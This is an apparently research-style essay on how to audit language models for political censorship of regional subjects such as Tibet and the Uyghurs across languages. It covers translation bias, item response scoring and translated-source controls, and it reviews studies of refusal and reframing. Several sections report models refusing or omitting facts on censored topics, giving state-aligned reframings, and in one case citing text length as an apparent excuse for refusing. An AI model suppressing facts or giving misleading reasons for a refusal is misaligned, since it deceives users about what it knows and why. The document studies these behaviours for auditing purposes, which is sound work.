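- **GlobalGap** = θ(culture-neutral, local language) − θ(culture-neutral, English)
- **KnowledgeGap** = LocalGap − GlobalGap

This is a difference-in-differences, the same kind of subtraction used to find the joint effect of language and subject in the Tibetan and French example. Local knowledge should not matter on the neutral questions, so GlobalGap estimates the handicap of using the local language. Subtracting it from LocalGap leaves the part that the handicap cannot explain. A positive KnowledgeGap means the local language helps with local facts more than we would expect from the model's general command of that language.

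#### Putting difficulty and ability on one scale

Percentages are a poor basis for this subtraction, because the two types of question may not be equally hard. Zhang and colleagues use an item response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here b is the difficulty of the question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent.

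Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in English and 0 in Nepali. On questions of difficulty 0, it scores 73 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Nepali, a gap of 23 points. On very easy questions, of difficulty −3, it scores 98 and 95 per cent, a gap of 3 points. The model's handicap in Nepali is the same in both cases, but percentages make it look much smaller on the easy questions.

The difficulty drops out of the comparison when the formula is written in log-odds:

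ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b

The researchers assume that a question has the same difficulty, b, in every language. Subtracting the English log-odds from the Nepali log-odds for the same question therefore cancels b and leaves only the difference in ability. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so the researchers fix the average difficulty at zero.

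#### The Telugu and Nepali figures

The average gaps, grouped by how much digital text the languages have, were as follows. Rounding explains the differences of 0.01.

| Languages, from least text to most | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
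| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the calculation is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly in English, a handicap of 1.22 would reduce that to 41 per cent in the local language. On culture-specific questions the gap is only 0.27, which would reduce it to 64 per cent. Models still do better in English on these questions, but by far less than their weak Telugu and Nepali would suggest.

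KnowledgeGap was positive in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language. The closed frontier models had some of the smallest language handicaps, so their local-language advantage usually showed in the uncorrected comparison too. Models adapted to a single language show a similar pattern. On Greek cultural questions, the average LocalGap was −0.26 for general models and +0.39 for Krikri, a Llama model adapted to Greek.

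The average KnowledgeGap in Chinese also differed by the developer's country, at 1.44 for six Chinese models and 0.74 for other models. A Chinese model that answers questions about China well in Chinese but worse in English may therefore simply have learned the material in Chinese.

### How far to trust the subtraction

The direction of translation probably makes KnowledgeGap too large. The neutral questions began in English, so any damage from translation lowers the local-language score. The cultural questions began in the local language, so damage lowers the English score. Suppose translation costs d₁ on the neutral questions and d₂ on the cultural ones, in units of ability:

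- GlobalGap = language handicap − d₁
- LocalGap = language handicap + true local advantage + d₂
- KnowledgeGap = true local advantage + d₁ + d₂

The two losses add up, so if each were 0.2, they would account for 0.4 of the 0.95 found for Telugu and Nepali. Native speakers checked the cultural translations, which should keep d₂ small, but the size of both losses is unknown. MultiLoKo's mother tongue effect has a similar bias, since only the English versions of its local questions are translations.

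Guessing also causes error, because the item response formula does not account for it. A model guessing at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, which shrinks the measured gap on hard questions. With a true language handicap of 1, for example, the measured gap could be 0.70 on moderately hard questions and 0.47 on harder ones. If the cultural questions were the harder set, the subtraction would show a local advantage of 0.23 where none existed. Zhang and colleagues excluded models that scored 35 per cent or less on any set, which reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

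The subtraction also assumes that weak Nepali hurts performance equally on both types of question. A physics problem with long sentences may require better Nepali than a question about the date of a festival, which would also raise KnowledgeGap.

These biases make the size of the advantage more doubtful than its existence. Translation errors alone would be unlikely to produce a positive result in 98 per cent of cases, and the frontier models often do better in the local language even before any correction. However, KnowledgeGap cannot show how many facts are missing, because a fact that a model never learned lowers the score in both languages and barely affects the gap between them. This makes it hard to accept in full Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that weaker answers in a local language come largely from poor command of the language rather than missing knowledge.

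### What a poor English answer means for an audit

Translating a local question into English removes the language handicap, but it can also cut off access to the fact. An auditor who tests only in English may mistake that loss for suppression. Invented scores for a model with no censorship show how:

| Questions | Asked in Tibetan | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| General science | 50 | 85 |
| Harmless Tibetan subjects | 45 | 40 |
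| Tibetan politics | 44 | 39 |

Comparison questions have to be local as well as harmless. In English, the model scores 85 on science and 39 on Tibetan politics, a gap that looks suspicious. Switching to English lowers the politics score by 5 points but raises the science score by 35, so a difference-in-differences with science as the comparison gives −5 − 35 = −40, which adds to the suspicion. Scores on harmless Tibetan subjects also fall by 5 points, so using those subjects as the comparison gives −5 − (−5) = 0.

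A result of zero does not rule out suppression either. If a developer had suppressed Tibetan politics equally in both languages, the scores might be 20 in Tibetan and 15 in English. The gap between languages would still be 5 points, so the subtraction would still give zero. This method detects only suppression that is stronger in one language than in the other, as some political censorship is. The auditor therefore also has to compare the scores for politics and harmless subjects within each language, but scarce data could again explain a difference between those scores.

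An auditor also can't translate a general English test into the local language and rely on it to predict local knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared such translations with tests written locally in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Across 29 models, the translated test had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, but only 0.51 with questions about Swedish people and events. Once the researchers controlled for model size and command of Swedish, the translated test did not significantly improve predictions of scores on those questions. They were also the only open-ended questions in the study, which may explain part of the difference.

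### Answers that change in content

Most of these tests use multiple-choice or short factual questions, but longer answers can differ between languages in ways that an accuracy score misses. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, none of which mentioned a culture. They gave the requests to five small and medium-sized open models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese. Another language model then graded the replies out of five.

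Replies in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili were consistently worse than those in the other three languages. To check whether the grader was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English. The replies originally written in English still scored higher, so the difference was in the content.

The content also shifted towards the culture associated with the language. Jain and Chopra translated every reply into English and asked the grading model to assign it to one of six cultures, such as Indian, Chinese or African. It usually picked the culture linked to the language of the original request. They also tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on factual questions about 29 regions, and its accuracy varied significantly with the query language. Adding random strings of characters to the questions caused no comparable variation, so changing the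 wording alone did not explain the differences.

In an audit, two different accounts of the same event are not enough to show that someone has altered one of them. A model asked about a local festival may describe its rituals when the question is in Tibetan and give advice for tourists when it is in English. The auditor should therefore check each reply against a list of specific facts that a complete answer should contain. The evidence is limited because language models did the grading and none of the models tested was a frontier model.

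### Does translation change how hard the question is?

All these comparisons assume that a question is equally difficult in both languages, which may not hold when the question contains a proper name. Tibet's second city appears in English as Shigatse, Xigazê and Rikaze, which comes from the Chinese form of the name. A model may answer questions about Shigatse well but fail on a question that calls the city Rikaze. Many Tibetans also have no family name and share a few common given names, so a name that is clear to readers of a local newspaper can be ambiguous to everyone else.

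Goldman and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by adding detail to questions before translating them. For example, they changed "Ambev" to "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". They made the same change in the original, so both versions carried the same information. Spelling is harder to fix. The article titles they gave as hints were in the source language, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing the name in its original form.

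Some terms have no English equivalent, such as tsampa, a Tibetan staple flour made from roasted barley. If a translator turns "Which grain is tsampa made from?" into a question about roasted barley flour, the question contains the answer. If the translator keeps the word "tsampa", the model can answer only if it recognizes the English loanword. Goldman and colleagues discarded questions that couldn't be translated, such as those about the meaning of a word. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes some of the most local knowledge from the test.

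Politically loaded names are a particular risk when the subject is censorship. "Xinjiang" is the official name of a region that many Uyghur exiles call East Turkestan, and the Chinese government increasingly uses "Xizang" for Tibet in English. The choice of name can change which texts the model draws on, and a filter may respond to one name but not the other. If the Uyghur version of a question uses one name and the English version uses the other, the two versions differ in politics as well as language.

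Machine translation adds its own errors, often in the languages where auditors depend on it most. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations with Google Translate's, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored only about 34 overall, lost 4 points on average and 22 in the worst-affected language, though its score rose in some languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports lower scores for low-resource languages when models translate a text into other languages and back. People who can check a translation are also harder to find for these languages.

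Such errors affect test results. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that they are associated with lower accuracy even after accounting for whether the model could answer the English original. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that translation mistakes and inconsistent extraction of answers had distorted the score gaps between languages on a standard mathematics test. Questions about regional politics are unlikely to fare better, since they contain more local names and customs to mistranslate than mathematics problems do.

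### Checking the translations

Native-speaker review is the most useful safeguard. Zhang and colleagues asked reviewers to rate each translation from 1 to 3, and kept only questions rated 3. That rating meant that the translation kept the original meaning and that someone could answer from the English alone. A rating of 1 meant that the translation was seriously misleading, and the share rated 1 was 7 per cent in Nepali, 5 per cent in Persian and zero in Telugu. Nepali and Telugu differed even though they have similarly little digital text, so an auditor can't assume that one language's error rate applies to another.

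Reviewers should see the answer options or the expected answer as well as the question. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) recommends translating a question and its options together, at least for sentence-completion tasks, because separate translation can break the connection between them. For names, the auditor can put the original spelling in brackets after the English form, and ask again with each common alternative. If the answer improves when "Rikaze" becomes "Shigatse", the earlier failure came from the name. Political names need the same treatment in both languages, with separate results for each name.

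Back-translation is a cheaper check. A second translator, or a different translation system, translates the English version back into the source language without seeing the original, and the auditor compares the two. This catches omissions, reversed meanings and wrong dates, but it misses mistakes that the return translation reverses. For example, "Rikaze" returns to the correct Tibetan name, although it may be the wrong choice for an English question, and a clumsy word-for-word translation can return perfectly. Back-translation can also raise false alarms when the return translation is wrong, which is more likely in a low-resource language. A mismatch is therefore a reason to consult a native speaker, who is still needed when the versions match.

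An auditor can also reduce bias from the direction of translation by writing half of each set of questions, sensitive and harmless, originally in the local language and half in English, with the same translators handling both sets. Translation losses should then be similar in the two sets and largely cancel in the subtraction. If the gap appears only among questions first written in one of the languages, translation is the more likely cause.

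## Does giving the model translated sources restore its answers?

A model can usually answer questions about ordinary facts once it is given the right document. In tests with recent facts from Wikipedia that the models could not answer unaided, large commercial models typically got more than 90 per cent right once they had the article, even when the article and the question were in different languages. If a model still fails with the document in its prompt, missing training text no longer explains the failure. If it succeeds, that is weaker evidence that the training text was missing, because a document can also lead a model to discuss a subject that its training taught it to avoid.

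Further training on Basque text improved models' answers about the Basque Country. That training requires access to a model's parameters, whereas anyone can put a document in the prompt.

### One question under four conditions

Suppose a Tibetan-language newspaper has reported who replaced a dismissed county official. In the translated-source control, an auditor asks for the new official's name in English under four conditions, again in separate conversations and without search:

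1. with no document (closed-book)
2. with an unrelated document, as a placebo
3. with the original article in Tibetan
4. with a faithful English translation of the article

The auditor does the same with many such questions and compares the scores. These invented scores show what each cause predicts:

| Cause of the poor closed-book answers | No document | Unrelated document | Tibetan original | English translation |
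|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 15 | 15 | 85 | 92 |
| Scarce data and weak reading of Tibetan | 15 | 15 | 35 | 92 |
| Suppression that also affects supplied text | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Suppression that supplied text overrides | 15 | 15 | 85 | 92 |

Subtracting the placebo score from the translation score gives the effect of having the facts, which is 77 points in the first row and −5 in the third. Subtracting the score with the original from the score with the translation gives the number of points lost when the model has to read Tibetan, which is 7 in the first row and 57 in the second. Suppression can push scores below the placebo score, because the article may contain words that trigger a filter that the question alone does not. If the model answers from the Tibetan article but refuses to answer from the English one, weak reading cannot be the cause, and a filter that recognises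 only English terms becomes more likely.

The placebo helps auditors avoid crediting the real article's content for improvements that have other causes. Auditors tend to run this control on questions the model has just got wrong, and on a second attempt it will get some of them right by chance. Adding any document may also change how the model responds, for example by making a refusal less likely. A good placebo, such as a report about an official in another county, matches the real article in length, language and style. The auditor needs one in Tibetan and one in English.

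Harmless Tibetan subjects need to be tested under the same four conditions. If translations restore the score to 92 on festivals but only to 60 on politics, scarce data cannot explain the 32-point gap, because the prompt contained the facts both times. The gap could still come from suppression, spillover from safety training, or harder articles.

The first and last rows of the table are identical, so recovery is evidence of scarcity but not proof. Training may stop a model from volunteering an account of a protest but not from reporting what an article says about one. Recovery also does not show that the model lacked the fact. On ECLeKTic, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash recalled some facts when given only an article's title.

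### Facts missing from one language's Wikipedia

WALDO, a benchmark from Microsoft and the University of Maryland, comes close to this control on a large scale. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from edits that volunteers had made since 2020 to Wikipedia articles in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali. They used fixed rules and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to look for edits that added a fact missing from the English article on the same subject, and kept about 0.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra turned these into 11,888 questions, each in both the source language and English. One question is when the Japanese cartoon character Cinnamoroll got an official YouTube channel.

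The researchers tested eight models, each on its own set of questions. They kept a question only if the fact dated from after the model's reported training cutoff and the model answered wrongly in both languages without any document. On average, 24 per cent of the questions passed, with totals ranging from 5,129 for GPT-4o to 968 for GPT-5.5. The researchers then gave each model two articles in random order, a source-language one that contained the fact and an English one that did not, and changed only the query language.

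The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The first two score columns are averages over the five languages. The last column comes from a further test in which the researchers also added an English translation of the fact to the English article.

| Model | Asked in the source language | Asked in English | Asked in English, with the fact in both articles |
|---|---|---|---|
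| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 78 | 98 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 86 | 74 | 96 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 70 | 52 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 92 | 99 |

The model had failed all of these questions without a document, so the articles restored most of the answers, even for small models. The query language made little difference to the five large commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). The three small open-weight models did worse when the question was in English and the fact was only in the other language, by 15.9 points for Llama, 12.1 for Qwen and 18.2 for Aya.

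Adding the translated fact raised the small models' scores in English by 20 to 32 points. This test is close to comparing an original document with its translation, and the gain suggests that these models had trouble using text in one language to answer a question in another. An auditor who gave a small model only a Tibetan article might mistake that trouble for reluctance to answer.

Bengali is the least-resourced of the five languages. With the Bengali article, GPT-4o answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly in Bengali and 97 per cent in English. Llama scored 91 and 79 per cent, and Aya 53 and 32. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how well they use Bengali text, so an auditor has to measure this for each model on harmless documents. But Bengali has more than 300 million speakers and some 64,000 Wikipedia articles, so these results may overstate how well models use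 Tibetan or Uyghur text.

In WALDO, Ki and colleagues did not test the case in which neither article contains the fact, so their results do not show how many answers the models would have got right on a second attempt anyway. The gains are so large that chance probably explains little of them. A greater limitation for audits of censorship is that most of the facts are uncontroversial, such as the place where a Scottish train derailed. A model that answers questions using an article about a derailment might still refuse to do so with an article about a banned protest.

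### When the documents disagree

Sources on regional politics often contradict one another. To see which source a model follows, Ki and colleagues changed the English articles so that they gave a different answer to the same question. In one article, they changed the launch date of Cinnamoroll's channel from 3 March to 7 April 2023.

All eight models tended to follow the article written in the language of the question. They gave the source-language article's answer an average of 55.7 points more often when asked in that language than when asked in English. GPT-5.5 cited the source-language article in 90 per cent of its replies to source-language questions and the English article in 80 per cent of its replies to English questions.

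The researchers then swapped the facts, putting the original in the English article and the altered one in the source-language article. The models still followed the language of the question, with gaps of 45 to 65 points. The pattern also held on a sample of 100 questions when the researchers added four web pages to the two articles. Article length, article order and whether the subject was local to the source language's region did not reliably explain the preference.

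This preference can look like censorship. Suppose an auditor gives a model an exile group's report in Uyghur and an official statement in Chinese, and the two give different numbers of arrests. Even without any political training, the model may give the exile group's figure when asked in Uyghur and the official one when asked in Chinese. To avoid this, the auditor can supply one account at a time or translate both into the same language.

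The preference may be stronger in languages with less text. In the three small models, changing the query language shifted the probability of the source-language article's answer by 28 points for Bengali and 13 for French. The answers themselves did not clearly follow this pattern.

Training can also change how a model uses documents. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small share of the conflicting questions to give the original fact in either language, and its gap fell from 63 points to about 2. A developer could presumably also train a model to ignore certain sources, so an auditor cannot assume that supplying a document avoids the effects of training.

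### Documents about disputed territories

Questions about disputed territories are closer to the subjects where people suspect censorship. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BORDERLINES, a set of multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. One asks whether Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, is a territory of Spain or Morocco. The researchers machine-translated each question into the claimants' languages, 49 across the whole set, and asked it without giving the model any sources.

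GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, named the country that controls a territory 77 per cent of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63 per cent of the time when asked in a rival claimant's. It assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. The exact figures are out of date, but one of the experiments shows why a test of translated sources needs a placebo. Telling GPT-4 to begin its replies with "As a UN peacekeeper" cut the difference between languages from 14 points to 7, although the phrase added no facts about any territory.

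A follow-up, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024), gave newer models ten Wikipedia passages with each question. Without the passages, GPT-4o mini tended to favour Russia's claim to Crimea. With them, it consistently chose Ukraine, whose claim most of the passages supported. This is direct evidence that supplied text can override the answer a model tends to give without it, although nothing suggests that OpenAI had trained the model to favour Russia.

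When the researchers supplied passages in a language other than that of the question, the usual bias reversed, and models' answers favoured the claimant whose language the passages were in. Passages in several languages made some models more consistent. For Cohere's Command-R, agreement between answers in different languages rose from 64 to 79 per cent. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 80 to 77 per cent when it received passages only in the language of the question.

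A model can give different answers from the same document depending on the language of the question. For the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, the search returned the same neutral English passage for questions in every language. GPT-4o argued that Vietnam's claims were well established when asked in Vietnamese, but described the islands as part of China, administered by a city in Hainan, when asked in simplified Chinese. An auditor who compares answers based on a document therefore has to keep both the document and the query language fixed.

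### When search fails before the model reads anything

Many chatbots can search the web for documents, but the search can fail to find the right ones. In the follow-up study, GPT-4o judged only 21.5 per cent of the retrieved passages relevant, under a strict definition that required them to discuss the territory's status directly. The researchers had made the search easier by limiting it to Wikipedia articles about the territories and their claimants, so a search of the whole web could miss more.

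Search systems also favour passages in the language of the question. The two that Li and colleagues tested were 1.29 and 1.64 times as likely to return such a passage as one in another language. When the question was in English, 94 per cent of the passages returned were in English, although the search covered the claimants' languages too. An English question about a Tibetan county might therefore never bring up the Tibetan newspaper article that answers it. An auditor who knows only that search was on could conclude that the model had read the article and withheld its contents.

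Some companies also block content with filters outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, sent 80 potentially sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They ran each question five times with search enabled and recorded the traffic between the chatbot's servers and the browser. They found blocking of questions, search results and finished answers. Sometimes the server had sent the browser a nearly complete answer, or a list of search results, that a separate filter hid from the user.

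The auditor should therefore choose a short passage by hand, confirm that it contains the answer, have a native speaker check the translation, and give every model exactly the same text. This also avoids relying on a search that returns mostly state media. If the company releases the model's weights, the auditor can run the model without the company's outer filters. Otherwise, the auditor should record the service's error messages separately from refusals that the model writes.

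### Documents on censored subjects

At least one large study has given models texts on censored subjects and counted refusals, although it asked them to repeat the texts rather than answer questions about them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) used 3,121 English Wikipedia pages on social issues, along with machine translations into Chinese. One group of pages covers subjects heavily censored on the Chinese web, including the persecution of the Uyghurs. From July to September 2025, the researchers regularly asked DeepSeek to repeat both the English and Chinese versions, and OpenAI's models to repeat only the English ones.

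DeepSeek refused 31.4 per cent of requests on these sensitive subjects in English and 30.5 per cent in Chinese. Across all subjects, it refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 4.9 per cent of the sensitive requests and GPT-5 refused 0.4 per cent.

Repeating a text requires no knowledge of its subject, so scarce data cannot explain DeepSeek's refusals. Weak command of the language cannot explain them either, since the refusal rate was nearly the same in both languages and low on other subjects. DeepSeek was also very consistent in English, where only 7 of the pages were refused on some dates and repeated on others. Many of its refusals were the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests that a filter, rather than the model, produced them.

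The same figures show why recovery does not rule out suppression. DeepSeek openly refused about 31 per cent of the requests on sensitive subjects, so an auditor who tried only two or three documents could easily see no refusals. Dai and colleagues also counted only open refusals, so a reply that quietly dropped a paragraph about detention camps instead of repeating the full text would not have been included in their refusal rates.

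Refusing a document does not prove deliberate suppression either. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged the Chinese sensitive subjects more often than any other category, usually for violence, which looks more like a side effect of safety training than deliberate suppression. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of the Uyghurs, mainly on the grounds that it was too long, but it repeated longer articles in more than 380 recorded cases. Using short passages makes it easier to recognise when length is an excuse.

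Other studies give the model only part of what a document would contain. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with influence campaigns, includes 50 factual claims critical of China, for example that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. It reports that ten of the 19 models handled these claims much like other political content, but compliance by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell by 64 points. Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before the model could answer. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the drop because the claim was already in the prompt.

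*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar test using photographs. Models received pictures of events in places such as Tiananmen Square, Tibet and Xinjiang, with a neutral request to describe them. In the published examples, Chinese models endorsed the state's position, used euphemisms or changed the subject. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the key facts in response to the same picture and request. However, a model needs some prior knowledge to recognise an event from a photograph, so a vague description could still reflect scarce data. A written article that names the event avoids this problem.

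No published study seems to have tested a censored regional subject with the full translated-source control, which combines closed-book questions, original and translated documents, a placebo, and a count of both refusals and omissions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) counts what models omit from descriptions of political figures, including human rights issues and crimes. For models that display their reasoning, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests checking for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

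An auditor who runs the full control could use recent facts, as WALDO does. For example, the auditor could choose a protest and a festival that both took place in Tibet after the model's training ended, so the model cannot have learned about either in training. The auditor then supplies a translated article about each, similar in length and difficulty, and asks the same kinds of question about both. If the model gives the date, place and organiser of the festival but repeatedly omits those of the protest, scarce training data cannot explain the difference. The remaining explanations are suppression and safety-training spillover.

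## How does known political censorship change with the language of the question?

The censorship built into Chinese models persists when the question is in English. On subjects that the Chinese government restricts, these models refuse far more often than American ones in both Chinese and English. The language of the question affects how favourable an answer is to China more than the model's country of origin does, except on Tibet and the Uyghurs, where the country of origin matters more. Because models have plenty of Chinese and English text to learn from, these subjects show what suppression looks like when a model knows the language well.

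### 145 questions about Chinese politics

The most detailed comparison of refusals is in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026). They wrote 145 questions in Chinese and translated them into English. Most ask for a description of a person, event, organisation or law. The subjects came from Human Rights Watch reports, censored posts on Chinese social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

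Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones. They held 100 conversations with nearly every model and asked each question once per conversation, in random order. Baidu's Ernie Bot answered only in Chinese, the others in both languages. The table shows the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Country | Year tested | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60 |
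| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32 |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10 |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 2023 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0 |

GPT-4 and the standard Llama 2 fell between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter and less accurate answers. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. Some replies disputed the question, and others left out the main facts. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu acknowledge that such errors can come from sparse training data as well as from censorship.

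### Why scarce data is a poor explanation

Decades of censorship have removed many accounts of protests from the Chinese-language web, but such accounts are plentiful in English. If the missing accounts were the main reason for the refusals, the Chinese models should refuse much less often when asked in English. Refusals were more common in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

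Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Mao Zedong, China's charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They confirmed that the censored Chinese search engine Baidu returned information on them. If Chinese models were simply weaker, or built for customers with different tastes, they should do worse on these questions too. Instead, the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably. The reasoning is another difference-in-differences, where R is the refusal rate:

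Excess refusals = [R(Chinese, sensitive) − R(American, sensitive)] − [R(Chinese, less sensitive) − R(American, less sensitive)]

A general tendency to refuse adds the same amount to both brackets, so it cancels out. Pan and Xu's own comparison understates the contrast because it sets the 30 questions against all 145, including those 30. For example, if BaiChuan refused none of the 30, its overall refusal rate of 60 per cent would mean it refused 76 per cent of the other 115.

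The American models are the reference for comparison. The GPT models gave completely inaccurate answers to at most a tenth of the questions, so most of the facts must have been available to a developer that wanted to collect them.

The case against scarcity as the explanation is weaker for regional subjects. Pan and Xu's full list of questions has 23 on ethnic issues, mostly about Tibet and Xinjiang, and all 23 are in the sensitive group. The less sensitive group has no questions about subjects such as Tibetan festivals or Uyghur music, so the comparison varies both how sensitive a subject is and how much text exists about it. One sensitive question is about a 2013 protest in a village near Xiamen, a far more obscure subject than Mao. The program that counted refusals also searched short replies for phrases such as "I do not know", so it would have counted an honest admission of ignorance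 as a refusal.

### What the developer's country can show

Comparing models by origin is useful because Chinese developers must follow rules that other developers do not. Before releasing a service to the public, they must pass a security assessment and prevent prohibited content, such as "inciting separatism". ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect in August 2023. That fits the theory that regulation causes refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate, and Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot establish the cause.

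Origin is also an imprecise label because it covers differences in training text, fine-tuning, customers and budget as well as law. A model can have more than one origin. DeepSeek released a version of its R1 model built on Meta's Llama, and companies elsewhere build on Chinese models. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) includes such derivatives when it examines China's influence abroad. An auditor therefore needs to know both which company sells a product and which model it is built on.

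### When language matters more

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), a bilingual study, seems to contradict Pan and Xu. Lim and Röttger found that the query language influenced answers more than the developer's country did, particularly on issues concerning China. They took 30 issues concerning China from American news and 30 concerning the United States from Chinese news, and combined them with 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or an outline for a report. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts.

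Four models answered them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative about the issue, or as a refusal. The percentages for the China-related issues were:

| Model | Entirely positive, English | Entirely positive, Chinese | Refused, English | Refused, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0 | 22.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
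| Llama 3.3 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 | 30.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 | 6.3 | 29.5 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

Switching to Chinese raised the share of entirely positive replies by an average of 13 points in the American models and 21 in the Chinese ones. OpenAI and Meta have no obvious reason to train their models to praise China in Chinese, so the 13-point rise more likely comes from their Chinese training texts, which include state-linked media, as Clark and Kiderra report in *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. That leaves about 8 points specific to the Chinese models. An auditor who tested only Qwen3 might have blamed Alibaba's training for the whole 23-point shift.

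#### The exception for Tibet and the Uyghurs

To compare the two effects, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the shares of replies in each category, for example in English and in Chinese. M is their average, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P · log(P / M) over the categories. The result is zero if the shares are identical and rises as they differ more. To measure the language effect, the researchers compared replies in the two languages from models developed in the same country. To measure the origin effect, they compared American and Chinese models in the same language.

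The average language effect was 0.066 and the average origin effect was 0.056. The difference is small, and individual issues vary much more:

| Issue | Effect of origin | Effect of language |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.467 | 0.172 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.104 | 0.348 |
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.088 | 0.224 |
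| China's approach to COVID-19 | 0.021 | 0.229 |

In the paper's results for individual issues, Tibet and the Uyghurs are the only two of the 30 China-related issues on which origin had a significantly larger effect than language, although the abstract says that language matters most on sovereignty and human rights. These two issues account for more than a third of the total origin effect across the 30.

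Asking in English rather than Chinese narrowed the difference between American and Chinese models on the Uyghurs and Tibet but left most of it. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was also lower in English. It fell from 0.94 to 0.60 for the Uyghurs and from 0.91 to 0.65 for Tibet.

#### Why the two studies differ

Pan and Xu mainly measured whether a model would describe a censored person or event at all. Lim and Röttger measured how favourably models wrote, often about subjects that Chinese media discuss openly, such as competition between Apple and Huawei. There is no reason to expect a model to refuse to write about Huawei, but it may write more favourably in Chinese because the Chinese texts it was trained on were more favourable.

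Language also has more room to affect how favourable an answer is than whether a model refuses. The American models almost never refused Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, so asking in English could hardly lower their refusal rate, whereas any model's answers can become more or less favourable.

On Tibet, the most relevant subject for a regional audit, Lim and Röttger found that the models refused fewer than 1 per cent of requests in either language, but that the Chinese models' replies were much more favourable to the government. A count of refusals would have missed nearly everything they found on this subject. Favourable writing is weaker evidence of deliberate suppression than refusal, because a model trained mostly on official accounts of Tibet may repeat them without further training. Lim and Röttger say that they cannot separate a developer's choices from differences in training text.

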